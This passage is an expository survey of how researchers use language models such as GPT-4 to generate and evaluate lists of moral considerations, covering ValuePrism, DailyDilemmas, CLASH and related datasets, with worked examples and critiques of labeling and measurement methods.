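# Generating and validating situation-specific moral considerations with language models

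## What moral considerations are and why models are asked to list them

A moral consideration is a value, right or duty that counts for or against an action without settling whether to do it. If someone is deciding whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts for it. Most people would accept both points, whether or not they would tell the lie. Since 2023, researchers have used language models (programs that write text in answer to a prompt) to list such considerations for tens of thousands of everyday situations, but judging the quality of the lists has been harder than generating them.

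### Considerations and verdicts

"It's wrong" and "it's fine" are verdicts on the lie. Honesty is what philosophers call a pro tanto reason. It counts against the lie, but another reason may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. There is a reason to tell it because it is funny, and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other. Two people can agree that honesty counts against the lie but reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much it counts.

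The idea owes a lot to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who called such considerations "prima facie duties". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that Ross recognized five basic ones: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good and not to harm others. He derived the duty not to lie from two of these, since a lie injures the person who hears it and breaks the implicit promise in any conversation to say what one really thinks. So where one list has a single entry, "honesty", another could fairly have two, which affects any count of the considerations a list has missed.

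Ross saw no general rules for comparing the strength of these duties. The strength of a consideration may also vary from case to case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called overlooking how factors interact the "additive fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* says that a factor that matters in one comparison of cases need not matter in the same way, or as much, in another. If this is right, a single master list of moral considerations is not enough, and someone has to write a new list for each situation.

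### Values, rights and duties

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sorts moral considerations into three types. Its dataset, ValuePrism, attaches 218,000 of them to 31,000 situations. A *value* is a good or ideal that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice. A *right* is a claim that someone holds against other people or society, such as a claim to education or to freedom from harm. A *duty* is an obligation to others or to society that holds whether or not the person wants to fulfill it.

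Two more terms describe how a consideration relates to a situation. *Relevance* is whether the consideration bears on the situation. Honesty is relevant to the lie, and Sorensen and colleagues use economic well-being as their example of something that is not. *Valence* is whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context or interpretation.

One situation in the ValuePrism dataset is "robbing for eating". GPT-4, the OpenAI model that wrote the dataset's lists in 2023, gave nine considerations for it. Survival, well-being, the right to food and a duty to survive support the robbery. Security, justice, the right to property, the duty to respect others' property and the duty to uphold the law oppose it. We can't decide whether a starving person may steal by counting the considerations on each side. The count also includes nearly the same claim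 twice, as the victim's right to property and as the robber's duty to respect that property.

GPT-4 listed honesty as "either" for using a friend's coupon, since using it may be honest if the friend agreed and dishonest if not. The friend's permission is closer to a condition than to a value, right or duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses "condition" for a fact that matters because it determines whether another consideration counts, as coercion can cancel the force of a promise. ValuePrism has no separate place for conditions. The short explanation that goes with each item may mention them, but otherwise the label "either" leaves them unstated.

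### From predicting verdicts to listing considerations

ValuePrism grew out of Delphi, a model that judged actions without first listing moral considerations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short judgment, such as "It's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "It's OK" for "killing a bear to save a child". On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi's answers matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the period. The public sent the online demonstration more than four million queries.

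A verdict alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. "It's OK" is consistent with both the view that the child's life outweighs the bear's and the view that bears don't count at all. A second complaint was about calling Delphi descriptive. Jiang and colleagues presented it as a model of the judgments people actually make, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model that generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. The line between descriptive and normative has stayed blurry. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 datasets, lists Delphi's training data under both kinds of theory.

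ValuePrism, from an overlapping team, sets out the considerations that might lie behind such verdicts. Its situations are queries that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration, which Sorensen and colleagues filtered from a pool of 1.3 million. When they grouped the situations by similarity, one cluster of 62 was about lying to friends to spare their feelings or keep the friendship. (A later dataset, DailyDilemmas, arrives at its values by way of the people whom an action affects.)

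Sorensen and colleagues favor lists because people disagree about moral questions. Machine-learning systems usually learn from majority votes, which discard the minority's views. If sixty people in a hundred find a lie acceptable, a model trained on the majority answer learns "acceptable" and nothing about what bothered the other forty. A list can include both groups' reasons. The team connects this to value pluralism, the view that there are many values that do not reduce to a single one, but does not take a hard stance on it. The lists don't seem to depend on pluralism, since even someone who thinks only pleasure matters has to weigh one person's pleasure against another's.

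*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published from 2020 to 2025, and found that all but one evaluated models on the verdicts they gave. Only 23 tested what the survey calls moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which facts of a case matter, and some of those did so indirectly, by changing the scenario and seeing whether the answer changed. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that there is often no single right answer where reasonable people disagree, yet 52 of the 69 papers scored models against a reference answer.

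Lists ease that problem but do not remove it. People who disagree about the lie can still agree on what bears on it, but some moral theories count loyalty to one's parents or country as a moral duty and others do not, so reasonable people can also disagree about what belongs on a list. The objection to Delphi also still partly applies. A list is less prescriptive than a verdict, but leaving off the friend's right to the truth takes a position, and so does marking an item "supports" or "opposes".

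### Why a model writes the lists

Sorensen and colleagues found it difficult to write a comprehensive set of values, rights and duties for a situation, and easier to check an existing one. They thought that their own attempts were more precise and that GPT-4's were often broader. Cost was another reason to use GPT-4, because the task takes so much thought that hiring crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) to write a dataset of this size would have been prohibitively expensive. GPT-4 produced the whole dataset for $1,043.80, or about half a cent per item. Having three crowdworkers check the lists for a tenth of the situations cost $4,680.

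The cost argument is solid. The breadth argument is weaker because the team itself describes it as anecdotal. They don't report how many considerations GPT-4 caught that they had missed, and the comparison covers only one model in 2023.

Checking is easier than writing only for items already on the list. Anyone can decide in a few seconds whether "honesty" bears on the lie. But to notice that a consideration is missing, the checker has to think of it first, which is the same hard task that led the team to use a model.

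### What a validator has to find out

Anyone who checks these lists has to establish whether the items are correct, whether the list is complete, and who was doing the judging.

Suppose a model lists ten considerations for the lie. Eight belong there: honesty, trust, kindness, the friend's well-being, the friendship itself, the friend's right to truthful information, a duty not to deceive and a duty to support friends. The other two, economic well-being and punctuality, do not. *Correctness*, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of the listed considerations that belong there, here 8/10, or 0.8. Now suppose a complete list would have sixteen considerations. *Completeness*, or recall, is the share of those sixteen that the model listed, here 8/16, or 0.5.

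There is a trade-off between precision and recall. A model that lists only honesty and the friend's well-being scores a perfect 1 for precision but 2/16, or 0.125, for recall. Listing every value, right and duty would give excellent recall, but precision would be so low that the list would be useless.

In practice the ten is easy to count, but the sixteen is made up, because nobody has the full list for any real situation. The total also depends on whether honesty counts as one item or as Ross's two. One way around this is to compare lists. In one of their studies, Sorensen and colleagues showed people two systems' lists for the same situation and asked which was more correct (fewer errors and irrelevant items) and which was more complete (more of the important considerations covered, regardless of errors). The answers rank the systems but don't measure how much both of them left out.

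All of this depends on someone deciding which considerations belong. An *annotator* is a person who rates the generated items, and the annotator pool is everyone who did so in a study. The wording of the question can strongly affect their ratings. An annotator may accept that a duty to survive is reasonable to bring up about the robbery but personally believe that there is no such duty, and would then answer "is this relevant?" and "do you agree?" differently.

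One annotator's opinion is weak evidence, so studies collect several and report how far they agree. The simplest figure is the unanimous rate, the share of items that every annotator marked as good. But annotators who answered at random would agree some of the time too. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The basic version, Cohen's kappa, is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more.

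Suppose two annotators rate the same 100 considerations, and each marks 90 as good and 10 as bad. They agree on 84 of them, 82 rated good by both and 2 rated bad by both. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes calculating chance agreement by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each answer and adding the results, which here gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which looks very low next to 84% agreement.

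If each annotator had instead marked half the items good and half bad, chance agreement would have been 0.5, the figure that *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives for two observers who each toss a fair coin. The same 84% agreement would then have produced a kappa of 0.68. A low kappa can therefore mean either that annotators disagree or that they gave nearly every item the same answer. The second explanation may apply to ValuePrism, whose annotators marked almost every item as good.

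## Generating values, rights and duties with a single prompt

Sorensen and colleagues sent each of ValuePrism's 31,000 situations to GPT-4 with the same prompt. GPT-4 wrote all the values, rights and duties for a situation in one reply, including their explanations and valence labels. This method is a kind of symbolic knowledge distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes structured examples and a smaller "student" model, here Kaleido, learns from them.

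### Choosing the situations

The team started with the 1.3 million Delphi queries, written between 2021 and 2023 by people who had agreed to let the researchers record the queries and use them for research. They removed questions with a keyword search. They used Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, to remove anything that was not an action or had nothing to do with morality. They did not train Flan-T5 for this, but included a few hand-picked queries in its prompt as examples.

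A disproportionate share of the queries was toxic or sexually explicit, and the team also used Flan-T5 to label those. They took 95% of the situations from the milder queries and drew the other 5% at random from the rest, to include offensive situations without letting them dominate. The number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the dataset's length, a measure of variety, rose from 0.23 to 0.36, presumably because the explicit queries often repeated one another.

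About one query in 42 remained after this filtering. Sorensen and colleagues don't report how many queries each filter removed or how often Flan-T5 misjudged one, so it is hard to know what they lost. The filter for moral relevance seems to have been loose, since "marrying audrey" and "Opening the refrigerator without apologising" both got through. The keyword filter probably lost more suitable queries, because it discarded ones like "should I lie to my friend?" for their form even though they were about real moral choices.

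The remaining situations reflect how people use an online demo. The largest cluster of similar situations, with 732, was about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest, about giving to charity, had 81. Killing or saving mosquitoes had 77, while the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) and killing a bear had 68 each. Killing a bear was one of the Delphi team's own examples, so some users were probably trying variations on it. Others seem to have been trying to trick the model with entries like "Killing a potato to save a frog".

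The bread thefts make up only 2.4% of the dataset, so they don't dominate it. But any average over ValuePrism reflects the situations that visitors to a website chose to type, which are not the same as the moral decisions people face. Sorensen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, lists the large number of moral dilemmas among the situations as one of the dataset's limitations. The situations are also very short. "Robbing for eating" doesn't specify who is robbing whom or how hungry they are, so GPT-4 had to guess these details.

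### The prompt

Most of the prompt is the same for every situation. In it, the team told GPT-4 to break the situation down into values, rights and duties and to generate "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", even where they conflict. The prompt then defines the three types in the same words as the paper and divides duties into perfect and imperfect ones. A perfect duty is one we owe to someone in particular. The prompt's example is the duty not to plagiarize, because plagiarism wrongs the person who did the work. We owe an imperfect duty, such as a duty to give to the poor, to nobody in particular, since no specific poor person can demand the money.

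GPT-4 had to explain in one to three sentences how each item related to the situation, then give the item's valence. It also had to label each duty as perfect or imperfect. If nothing of a given type was relevant, it had to write "N/A". The prompt included a blank template to show the layout but no finished example, so GPT-4 determined the number of items and their wording.

"Values that people may hold" is an easy standard to meet, because GPT-4 only had to suppose that somebody might raise a consideration, not find it sound. Many of the explanations hedge with phrases like "some may argue", and it is difficult to call an item wrong when it claims only that some people might think so.

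The order of the output matters too. Language models write from left to right, and the valence label comes after the explanation, so the label depends on how GPT-4 has just explained the consideration. With a different explanation, the same value could have received a different label.

### From replies to a dataset

GPT-4 wrote the lists between May and July 2023, and Sorensen and colleagues published the final paper in March 2024. They used regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text by its format, to split the replies into records. Each record holds the situation, the type of consideration, its name, the explanation and the valence.

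| Type | Total | Distinct wordings | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

That makes about seven items per situation. The $1,043.80 cost of the run works out to roughly three cents a situation.

GPT-4 reused the names of values far more than the names of duties. Each distinct value appears about 23 times on average, and each distinct duty fewer than six times. Values tend to have one-word names like "justice", while duties are phrases whose wording can vary. The counts of distinct entries therefore overstate how many different ideas the dataset contains. "Duty of honesty", "Duty to be honest", "Duty to be truthful" and "Duty to tell the truth" are four separate entries, and so are "Property", "Property Rights" and "Right to Property". Anyone counting how often honesty comes up has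 to merge the wordings first. A fixed vocabulary would have avoided these duplicates, but GPT-4 could not then have written something as specific as the "Duty to consider animal welfare" that it listed for giving a friend a dog.

The team checked the generated text for offensive content by hand and with toxicity filters. They don't mention removing weak or irrelevant items, so ValuePrism is roughly as good as GPT-4's first attempt. When crowdworkers later checked the items, all three annotators rated 91% of them as good. The team releases the data only on request and for research, and advises against using it for real decisions or advice.

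### Speeding to the hospital

Sorensen and colleagues print ten of GPT-4's outputs, which they chose at random after excluding offensive situations. One is for "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". GPT-4 listed eight considerations:

| Type | Consideration | GPT-4's reason, in brief | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | High speed raises the risk to the driver, passengers and others | Opposes |
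| Value | Well-being | The wife may need urgent care | Supports |
| Value | Respect for the law | Obeying traffic laws is part of living in a society with rules | Opposes |
| Right | Right to access healthcare | The wife has a right to timely medical attention | Supports |
| Right | Right to safety | Other drivers and pedestrians have a right not to be endangered | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | A spouse must look after his wife's safety and well-being | Supports |
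| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Citizens have a responsibility to follow the law, including speed limits | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Drivers must respect the safety of others on the road | Opposes |

Nearly all the items here concern the wife's medical need, the danger of a crash or the law. The medical need appears as her well-being, her right to healthcare and her husband's duty to protect his family. The danger appears as safety, the right to safety and the duty to drive responsibly. The law appears twice. Five of these items weigh against speeding and three weigh in favor, but they represent only two concerns against it and one in favor.

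Some of the repeats add something. The value of safety covers the driver and passengers, who stand to gain from the trip, while the right to safety belongs to other drivers and pedestrians, who do not. The duty to protect one's family gives the husband a reason to hurry that a stranger would not have. The duty to drive responsibly adds much less, since it is mostly the pedestrians' right to safety restated as a duty of the driver. Respect for the law and the duty to obey it are hard to tell apart.

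GPT-4's labels for the hospital query are debatable. It gave every item a definite valence, never "either", even though the query doesn't include the reason the wife is going to the hospital. GPT-4 wrote only that she "may require urgent medical attention", and then labeled her well-being as supporting the action. If she has a routine appointment, her well-being is hardly a reason to speed, and a crash would hurt her too. For the friend's coupon, GPT-4 answered "either" when a fact was missing. Most people would read the hospital query as an emergency, so "supports" is defensible, but GPT-4 treated missing facts inconsistently across the two outputs.

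The duty to protect one's family has a similar problem. GPT-4 explains that this duty covers the wife's safety as well as her medical care, and she is presumably in the car. The right to healthcare is debatable for another reason. A right is a claim against someone, and the wife's claim to prompt treatment is most naturally against the hospital or the health system, so it may do little to justify endangering pedestrians on the way there.

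### Trade-offs in the design

Asking GPT-4 for everything that might be relevant brings in considerations that a person in a hurry would skip. For giving a man a fish, the dataset lists compassion in favor and self-reliance against, and many people do think handouts can undermine self-reliance. But some of the other considerations are strained. One of the ten printed situations is giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf. GPT-4 listed the students' right to education as opposing the gift, because a speaker might not improve their education. A useless gift may be tactless, but it doesn't infringe anyone's right to education. For opening the refrigerator without apologizing, GPT-4 listed a duty to respect others' property, because the refrigerator might be shared.

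Sorensen and colleagues were aware of this danger, that a model will contrive a reason for or against something when no reasonable person would hold it, and they compare it to false balance in news reporting. They tested the system built around Kaleido on ten plainly good actions they had written, such as making a friend smile, and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide, and found no contrived items in the output. They call this limited evidence, which seems right, since they did not test GPT-4 and contrived items are probably more common for minor, unusual cases like the refrigerator than for genocide.

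The "N/A" option helps somewhat. For "Calling your dad on his birthday", GPT-4 wrote "N/A" under rights instead of inventing a father's right to a phone call or some right for the speaker.

The three headings probably cause much of the overlap, because they lead GPT-4 to list the same concern under each. For stealing a billion dollars from a corrupt corporation, it listed respect for property as a value, the right to property as a right and the duty not to steal as a duty. Some views don't fit under any heading. When the team later asked people what the lists had left out, they got answers like "do what is correct", which is not a value, right or duty in any useful sense. Sorensen and colleagues count this as a weakness of the framework. GPT-4 also listed utilitarianism, a whole moral theory, as a value. Utilitarianism often appears alongside human life in situations that resemble the trolley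 problem.

Sorensen also notes as a limitation that most of the values are phrases of only a few words. Such short names can hide differences in meaning. GPT-4 listed justice as opposing robbery for food, because robbery violates the victim's rights, but as supporting the theft from the corrupt corporation, because that theft might be retribution. These are different ideas of justice, but a researcher who kept the names and labels without the explanations would see only that justice sometimes supports stealing and sometimes opposes it.

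The team did not ask GPT-4 how much each consideration matters. There is a good argument for this, since a single set of weights from GPT-4 would be close to a verdict. But without weights, the chance of killing a pedestrian and merely breaking a traffic law look equally important in the hospital list. The same eight items, with the same labels, could also apply to driving 5 mph over the limit, which most people would judge very differently.

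Sometimes GPT-4 used the valence label to express weight anyway. For the Bluetooth speaker, it labeled inclusivity "either", explaining that it might not count strongly in favor of the gift. So "either" can mean that the valence depends on a missing fact, as with the coupon, or that the support is weak.

The team collected labels marking duties as perfect or imperfect but left them out of the final dataset. They don't give a reason, but the labels were inconsistent. GPT-4 labeled the duty to obey the law perfect for speeding and for declaring one's income to the tax agency, but imperfect for robbing to eat and for stealing from the corporation. The definition in the prompt would not have settled these cases, because it isn't obvious to whom in particular we owe obedience to the law. Dropping the labels was probably right, though reliable ones would have helped show whom an action wrongs.

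The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties didn't disappear completely. The team told GPT-4 not to use the words "perfect" and "imperfect" in its explanations, but it did anyway, and some of those explanations are in the dataset. One about making a boyfriend lovely breakfasts when he complains that they are making him fat mentions an "imperfect duty" to be considerate without defining the term. Kaleido learned to use these words from its training data.

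The prompt also has no step for identifying whom an action affects. The pedestrians on the way to the hospital are on the list because GPT-4 happened to include a right that belongs to them. For another situation, it might just as easily have left out the people who could be harmed most, and the procedure has no check that would catch the omission.

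## Generating values from the people an action affects

For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write a dilemma, imagine how each option could go wrong, and name everyone involved before listing values for each party. The resulting dataset has 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two options and a list of values for each option. Chiu and colleagues wanted to find out which values language models favor when they have to choose, so the two lists had to differ.

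### One dinner, step by step

The procedure starts from a short action in Social Chemistry, a 2020 dataset that draws on Reddit posts. To get dilemmas without an obvious answer, Chiu and colleagues chose actions with an anticipated agreement of 50%, or of 75% to 90%. Actions near 90% are hardly contested, so GPT-4 had to invent much of the conflict, and the resulting dilemma sometimes had little to do with the original action. For example, "Staying at a stable job" became a dilemma about exposing a pharmaceutical company that hides a drug's side effects.

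The paper's worked example begins with "When you don't like a certain food, eating it." GPT-4 expanded this into three sentences, a background, a complication and a question: You are a guest at a friend's house and dislike the dish. Your friend put a lot of effort into it. Do you force yourself to eat it to avoid hurting your friend's feelings, or admit that you don't like it? The prompt required the question to start with "Do", "Does", "Should" or "Would", so the only options are to do the thing or not.

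GPT-4 then wrote a story of about 80 words on the bad consequences of each option. If you eat the dish, you get food poisoning, your friend feels guilty and the friendship becomes tense. If you don't, your friend feels hurt and embarrassed and thinks you're ungrateful. Chiu and colleagues justify asking only for bad consequences by citing loss aversion, the psychological finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

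From the stories, GPT-4 named the direct parties, who bear the immediate consequences, and the indirect parties, whom the effects reach later. It gave each party one or more values in a short phrase, and finally wrote a one-sentence reason for each value. These are the lists for the dinner:

| Option | Party | Value | GPT-4's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | You | Respect for others' effort | You acknowledge the work behind the meal |
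| Eat | You | Self-sacrifice | You put up with discomfort to spare your friend's feelings |
| Eat | Friend | Care | Making you a meal was considerate and kind |
| Eat | Friend | Effort | Your friend spent time and energy on the meal |
| Eat | Other guests | Observance | They see what you do and it may influence them |
| Eat | Health care providers | Professionalism, responsibility | They have a duty to care for you if you become sick |
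| Don't eat | You | Honesty | You express your true feelings about the food |
| Don't eat | You | Authenticity | You don't pretend to like something you dislike |
| Don't eat | Friend | Effort | Your friend made an effort to cook for you |
| Don't eat | Friend | Vulnerability | Cooking for you exposed your friend to criticism |
| Don't eat | Other guests | (none given) | They see what you do and it may influence them |

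### Values served and values at risk

"Effort" appears under both options, with almost the same reason each time, so listing it doesn't help distinguish them. Your friend cooked the meal before you decided anything, so neither option changes the effort. That effort is a reason to eat, which GPT-4 had already listed as respect for others' effort.

Chiu and colleagues measured a model's preference for a value by subtracting the number of times the value was neglected from the number of times it was selected. A value counts as selected when it is listed under the option the model picks, and as neglected when it is listed under the other option. If the model declines the dish, effort is selected once and neglected once, which cancels out. Honesty and authenticity each rightly gain a point. But vulnerability also gains a point, even though your friend's vulnerability is a reason to eat the dish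 and declining it hurts them.

The procedure seems to mix values that an option serves with values that it threatens. Not eating serves honesty, but it puts your friend's feelings at risk. GPT-4 drew the parties' values from stories about harm, which made it more likely to list what an option threatens, and the scoring then counts every listed value as one the option serves. ValuePrism's valence label would have exposed this problem, because GPT-4 would have had to mark vulnerability as opposing the refusal.

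The health care providers are a different problem, because they are on the list only because GPT-4 made up the food poisoning. Nothing in the dilemma suggests the food is unsafe, and disliking a dish doesn't make it more likely to poison you. Yet a model that chooses to eat is still scored as favoring professionalism. A risk of food poisoning would make your own health relevant to the decision, but neither list includes it.

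Some of the other values come from the wording of the question, which already contains "honestly" and "to avoid hurting your friend's feelings", so GPT-4 was partly repeating values that it had written into the dilemma. Honesty also applies to admitting that you dislike the dish, which is different from leaving it uneaten, because a guest could leave it and claim to be full.

### What the extra steps add to a single prompt

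Asking who is directly and indirectly affected makes it harder to forget people like the pedestrians in the hospital example. It also helps anyone checking the list, since a missing person is probably easier to notice than a missing value. Because each value is linked to the person who holds it, a reader can see whose interests an option neglects.

The drawback is that each step accepts the previous step's output without checking it. ValuePrism's considerations were generated directly from situations that people typed, whereas the health care providers' professionalism was generated several steps after the seed, from one doubtful sentence in a story. The stories also aren't assigned probabilities. Hurt feelings are a likely result of refusing a friend's cooking and food poisoning is an unlikely result of eating it, but both generate values in the same way.

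Asking only for bad consequences is more defensible than it seems, because when two options are mutually exclusive, a benefit of one is often a harm avoided by not choosing the other. For example, a story about staying silent can include the patients whom the hidden side effects would harm. Some benefits are harder to find this way. Your friend might prefer to know what you like and cook something else next time, but a story about how honesty goes wrong is unlikely to include that.

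GPT-4 could have listed the parties directly from the dilemma, without the stories. The stories do add parties, as Chiu and colleagues intended, but the dinner example suggests that the additional ones can be the least relevant. One could test whether the stories improve the list by running the procedure with and without them on the same dilemmas and having people compare the results.

### From 50,000 dilemmas to 1,360

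GPT-4 produced more than 50,000 dilemmas this way. Chiu and colleagues dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301 values. They sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics, such as family, the workplace, wildlife, and religion and tradition. They sampled 80 dilemmas from each topic, for a total of 1,360.

The equal shares keep any one topic from dominating, but they also give dilemmas about wildlife as much weight as dilemmas about work. An average over the dataset is therefore an average over topics, and says little about how often people face each kind of choice. (A comparison with real Reddit posts bears on how realistic the dilemmas are, not on this balance.)

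The cut to 301 values is more of a problem. A threshold of 100 in 50,000 removes any value that comes up in fewer than one in 500 dilemmas, however important it is in those. Suppose the guest keeps kosher and the dish contains pork. Religious dietary law would be the most important consideration, but it would hardly ever come up in other dilemmas, so it would probably be cut. Considerations specific to a situation tend to be rare, so the cut works against the idea of writing a new list for each case.

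Which values are kept also depends on wording. "Lawfulness", "respect for law", "rule of law" and "upholding law" are separate entries among the 301 because each was common enough to be kept on its own. A rarer concern might appear under three names in 60 dilemmas each, and so be dropped despite coming up in as many as 180 dilemmas. GPT-4's habits, including any Western slant, also influence which values are frequent enough to keep.

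Frequency does not guarantee quality either. The 301 values include "girlfriend", "partner" and "emotional well", which look like mistakes in splitting GPT-4's output, such as recording a party's name as the value. "Deceit" and "distrust" are harms, not goods that anyone pursues. GPT-4 assigned "observance" to the other guests, apparently because they would observe you, and it stayed on the list with 104 dilemmas. The list also doesn't distinguish between values, rights and duties, so "right to know" and "duty of care" both count as values.

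Cutting rare values has a practical reason, since a model's preference for a value means little if it rests on one or two choices. But the threshold doesn't really prevent this, because a value in 100 of 50,000 dilemmas would appear in only about three of the final 1,360 if the sample were random. Merging similar wordings before counting would have kept more concerns and given each one more data.

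### One value per option

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, did merge differently worded values. They started from 5,728 dilemmas posted to four Reddit advice forums, which covered careers, friendship, questions for men, and questions for women. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, each dilemma with the costs and benefits of its two options, and it named the "single most dominant core value" behind each option in one to four words. For someone deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it named fulfillment for moving and stability for staying.

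This produced 2,288 distinct values. Chen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of meaning into 175 clusters, then 33, then four broad ones, such as "Security & Stability". Grouping can keep a rare value as part of a larger cluster, whereas a frequency cutoff would have deleted it. The prompt also specifies the value that a choice "seeks to uphold", which should exclude values that the choice only puts at risk.

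However, allowing only one value per option limits each dilemma to at most two considerations. Someone may stay in a small town for stability, for an aging parent and for old friends, but GPT-4o had to pick one of these reasons. Picking the dominant value means judging how much each one matters, and the longer lists were meant to leave that judgment to the reader. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an option may involve several values and call their approach a simplification.

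Two authors checked whether 800 of the labels were appropriate in context, and both accepted 92%, with a kappa of 0.833. "Stability" and "family" could both pass that test for staying in the small town, so the 92% is better evidence that the labels are reasonable than that they are the dominant ones. This difference affects the study's main result, that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favored "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection". If GPT-4o labeled staying as stability, a model that recommends the city counts as choosing growth over security, and the comparison leaves out the parent and the friends.

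The costs and benefits came from a language model rather than from the posters. The posts are from a dataset by Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), described in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, read each post and write three costs and three benefits for each option. People who checked the output for 100 posts judged about 90% of these reasons accurate. The first reason in each list did slightly better than the next two, as one would expect if the model sometimes padded its lists to reach three. Those 100 posts came from a general advice forum that Chen and colleagues left out, so the figure may not apply to the posts they used. Still, asking for both the costs and the benefits in a real person's situation makes something like the food poisoning less likely.

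### Human-written cases and edited values

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, went further and had people edit the values. Their 345 dilemmas are long cases from medicine, business, journalism and government, written by people and published on ethics websites. GPT-4o drafted one reason for the action and one against it. Eight students then revised the drafts using a 13-point checklist.

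To address the "effort" problem, one item on the checklist requires the editor to reword a value if someone who cares about it could support either side. In the example, one person manipulates another, and GPT-4o gives "autonomy" as the reason against it. But a reader might think the manipulator also has the autonomy to express an opinion. "Being careful not to manipulate others" avoids this ambiguity. Under the checklist, "autonomy" and "freedom" are also too broad, and many of DailyDilemmas' 301 values would fail the same standard.

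Lee and colleagues needed reasons this clear because they used them to write fictional characters, some of whom favor one side and some of whom hold both values equally. They then asked models whether each character would accept the action. The right answer for an evenly torn character is "ambiguous", which GPT-5 gave only 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. Three students who answered such questions agreed almost perfectly (average kappa 0.985). Their agreement shows that the character descriptions are clear, but not that the two reasons behind them are the most important ones in the case.

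In one case, a psychiatrist, Dr. Lao, considers training to give hormone therapy. His patient Jessie, a 15-year-old transgender girl, has stopped talking about her worries, perhaps because she fears he would delay her treatment. The edited reasons are "Addressing healthcare disparities for transgender patients" and "Maintaining the integrity of therapeutic relationships". Both are relevant and clearly on opposite sides, but neither mentions Jessie's wish to have Dr. Lao manage her treatment or the anxieties she may be hiding. Editors following the checklist are supposed to cover all the major reasons in a phrase of two to ten words. One of its examples merges the risk of public protests and the risk of conflict with a family into "Avoiding potential disputes", which omits the people that DailyDilemmas names explicitly.

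The rule against double meanings also has a drawback, because some considerations support both sides. ValuePrism can record these as "either", but in CLASH the editor has to reword them until they support only one.

### When other studies reuse the labels

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the DailyDilemmas team, keeps the procedure but changes how it handles values. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write dilemmas for AI systems and to sort the values into 16 predefined classes, so it needs no frequency cut. Two annotators also rated how strongly each value supports its action in 150 dilemmas, and the average was 4.25 on a scale where 5 means "strongly supports". DailyDilemmas would have benefited from this check, since "vulnerability" would presumably score badly as a reason to refuse the dinner.

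Other researchers have built on the original labels. Lee and colleagues matched their edited reasons to DailyDilemmas' 301 values, applying a list that GPT-4 produced from everyday dilemmas to medical and political ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used the labels unchanged to measure the preferences of ten models. In one of their examples, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. The values for not disclosing are "self", "independence" and "privacy". "Self", like "emotional well", is probably a truncated term.

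Nair and Wang calculated preferences with TrueSkill, an algorithm for ranking players in team games. The values under each option form a team, and when a model picks an option, the ratings of that team's values rise and the other team's fall. If a value is on the wrong team, its rating moves in the wrong direction. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many dilemmas. But if GPT-4 regularly listed vulnerability under the option that hurts the vulnerable person, models that avoid hurting people would seem to give vulnerability less weight than they do.

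The study's main finding was that the preferences behind models' short answers correlate only weakly with those in their longer arguments. Labeling errors may explain part of this, since the short-answer preferences depend on the DailyDilemmas labels, while GPT-4o assigned new values to the long arguments. But errors in the original labels can't explain all of it, because the correlation was also weak between long arguments of different lengths, which don't use those labels.

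## Overgenerating considerations and filtering them with a trained model

GPT-4 wrote each ValuePrism list in one pass, and every item it generated went into the dataset. Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Kaleido, on those lists. Kaleido proposes 100 considerations for a situation and scores each one for relevance, and a short program discards most of them. People who compared the final lists preferred Kaleido's to GPT-4's, but Kaleido's were also longer.

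### Four tasks from one dataset

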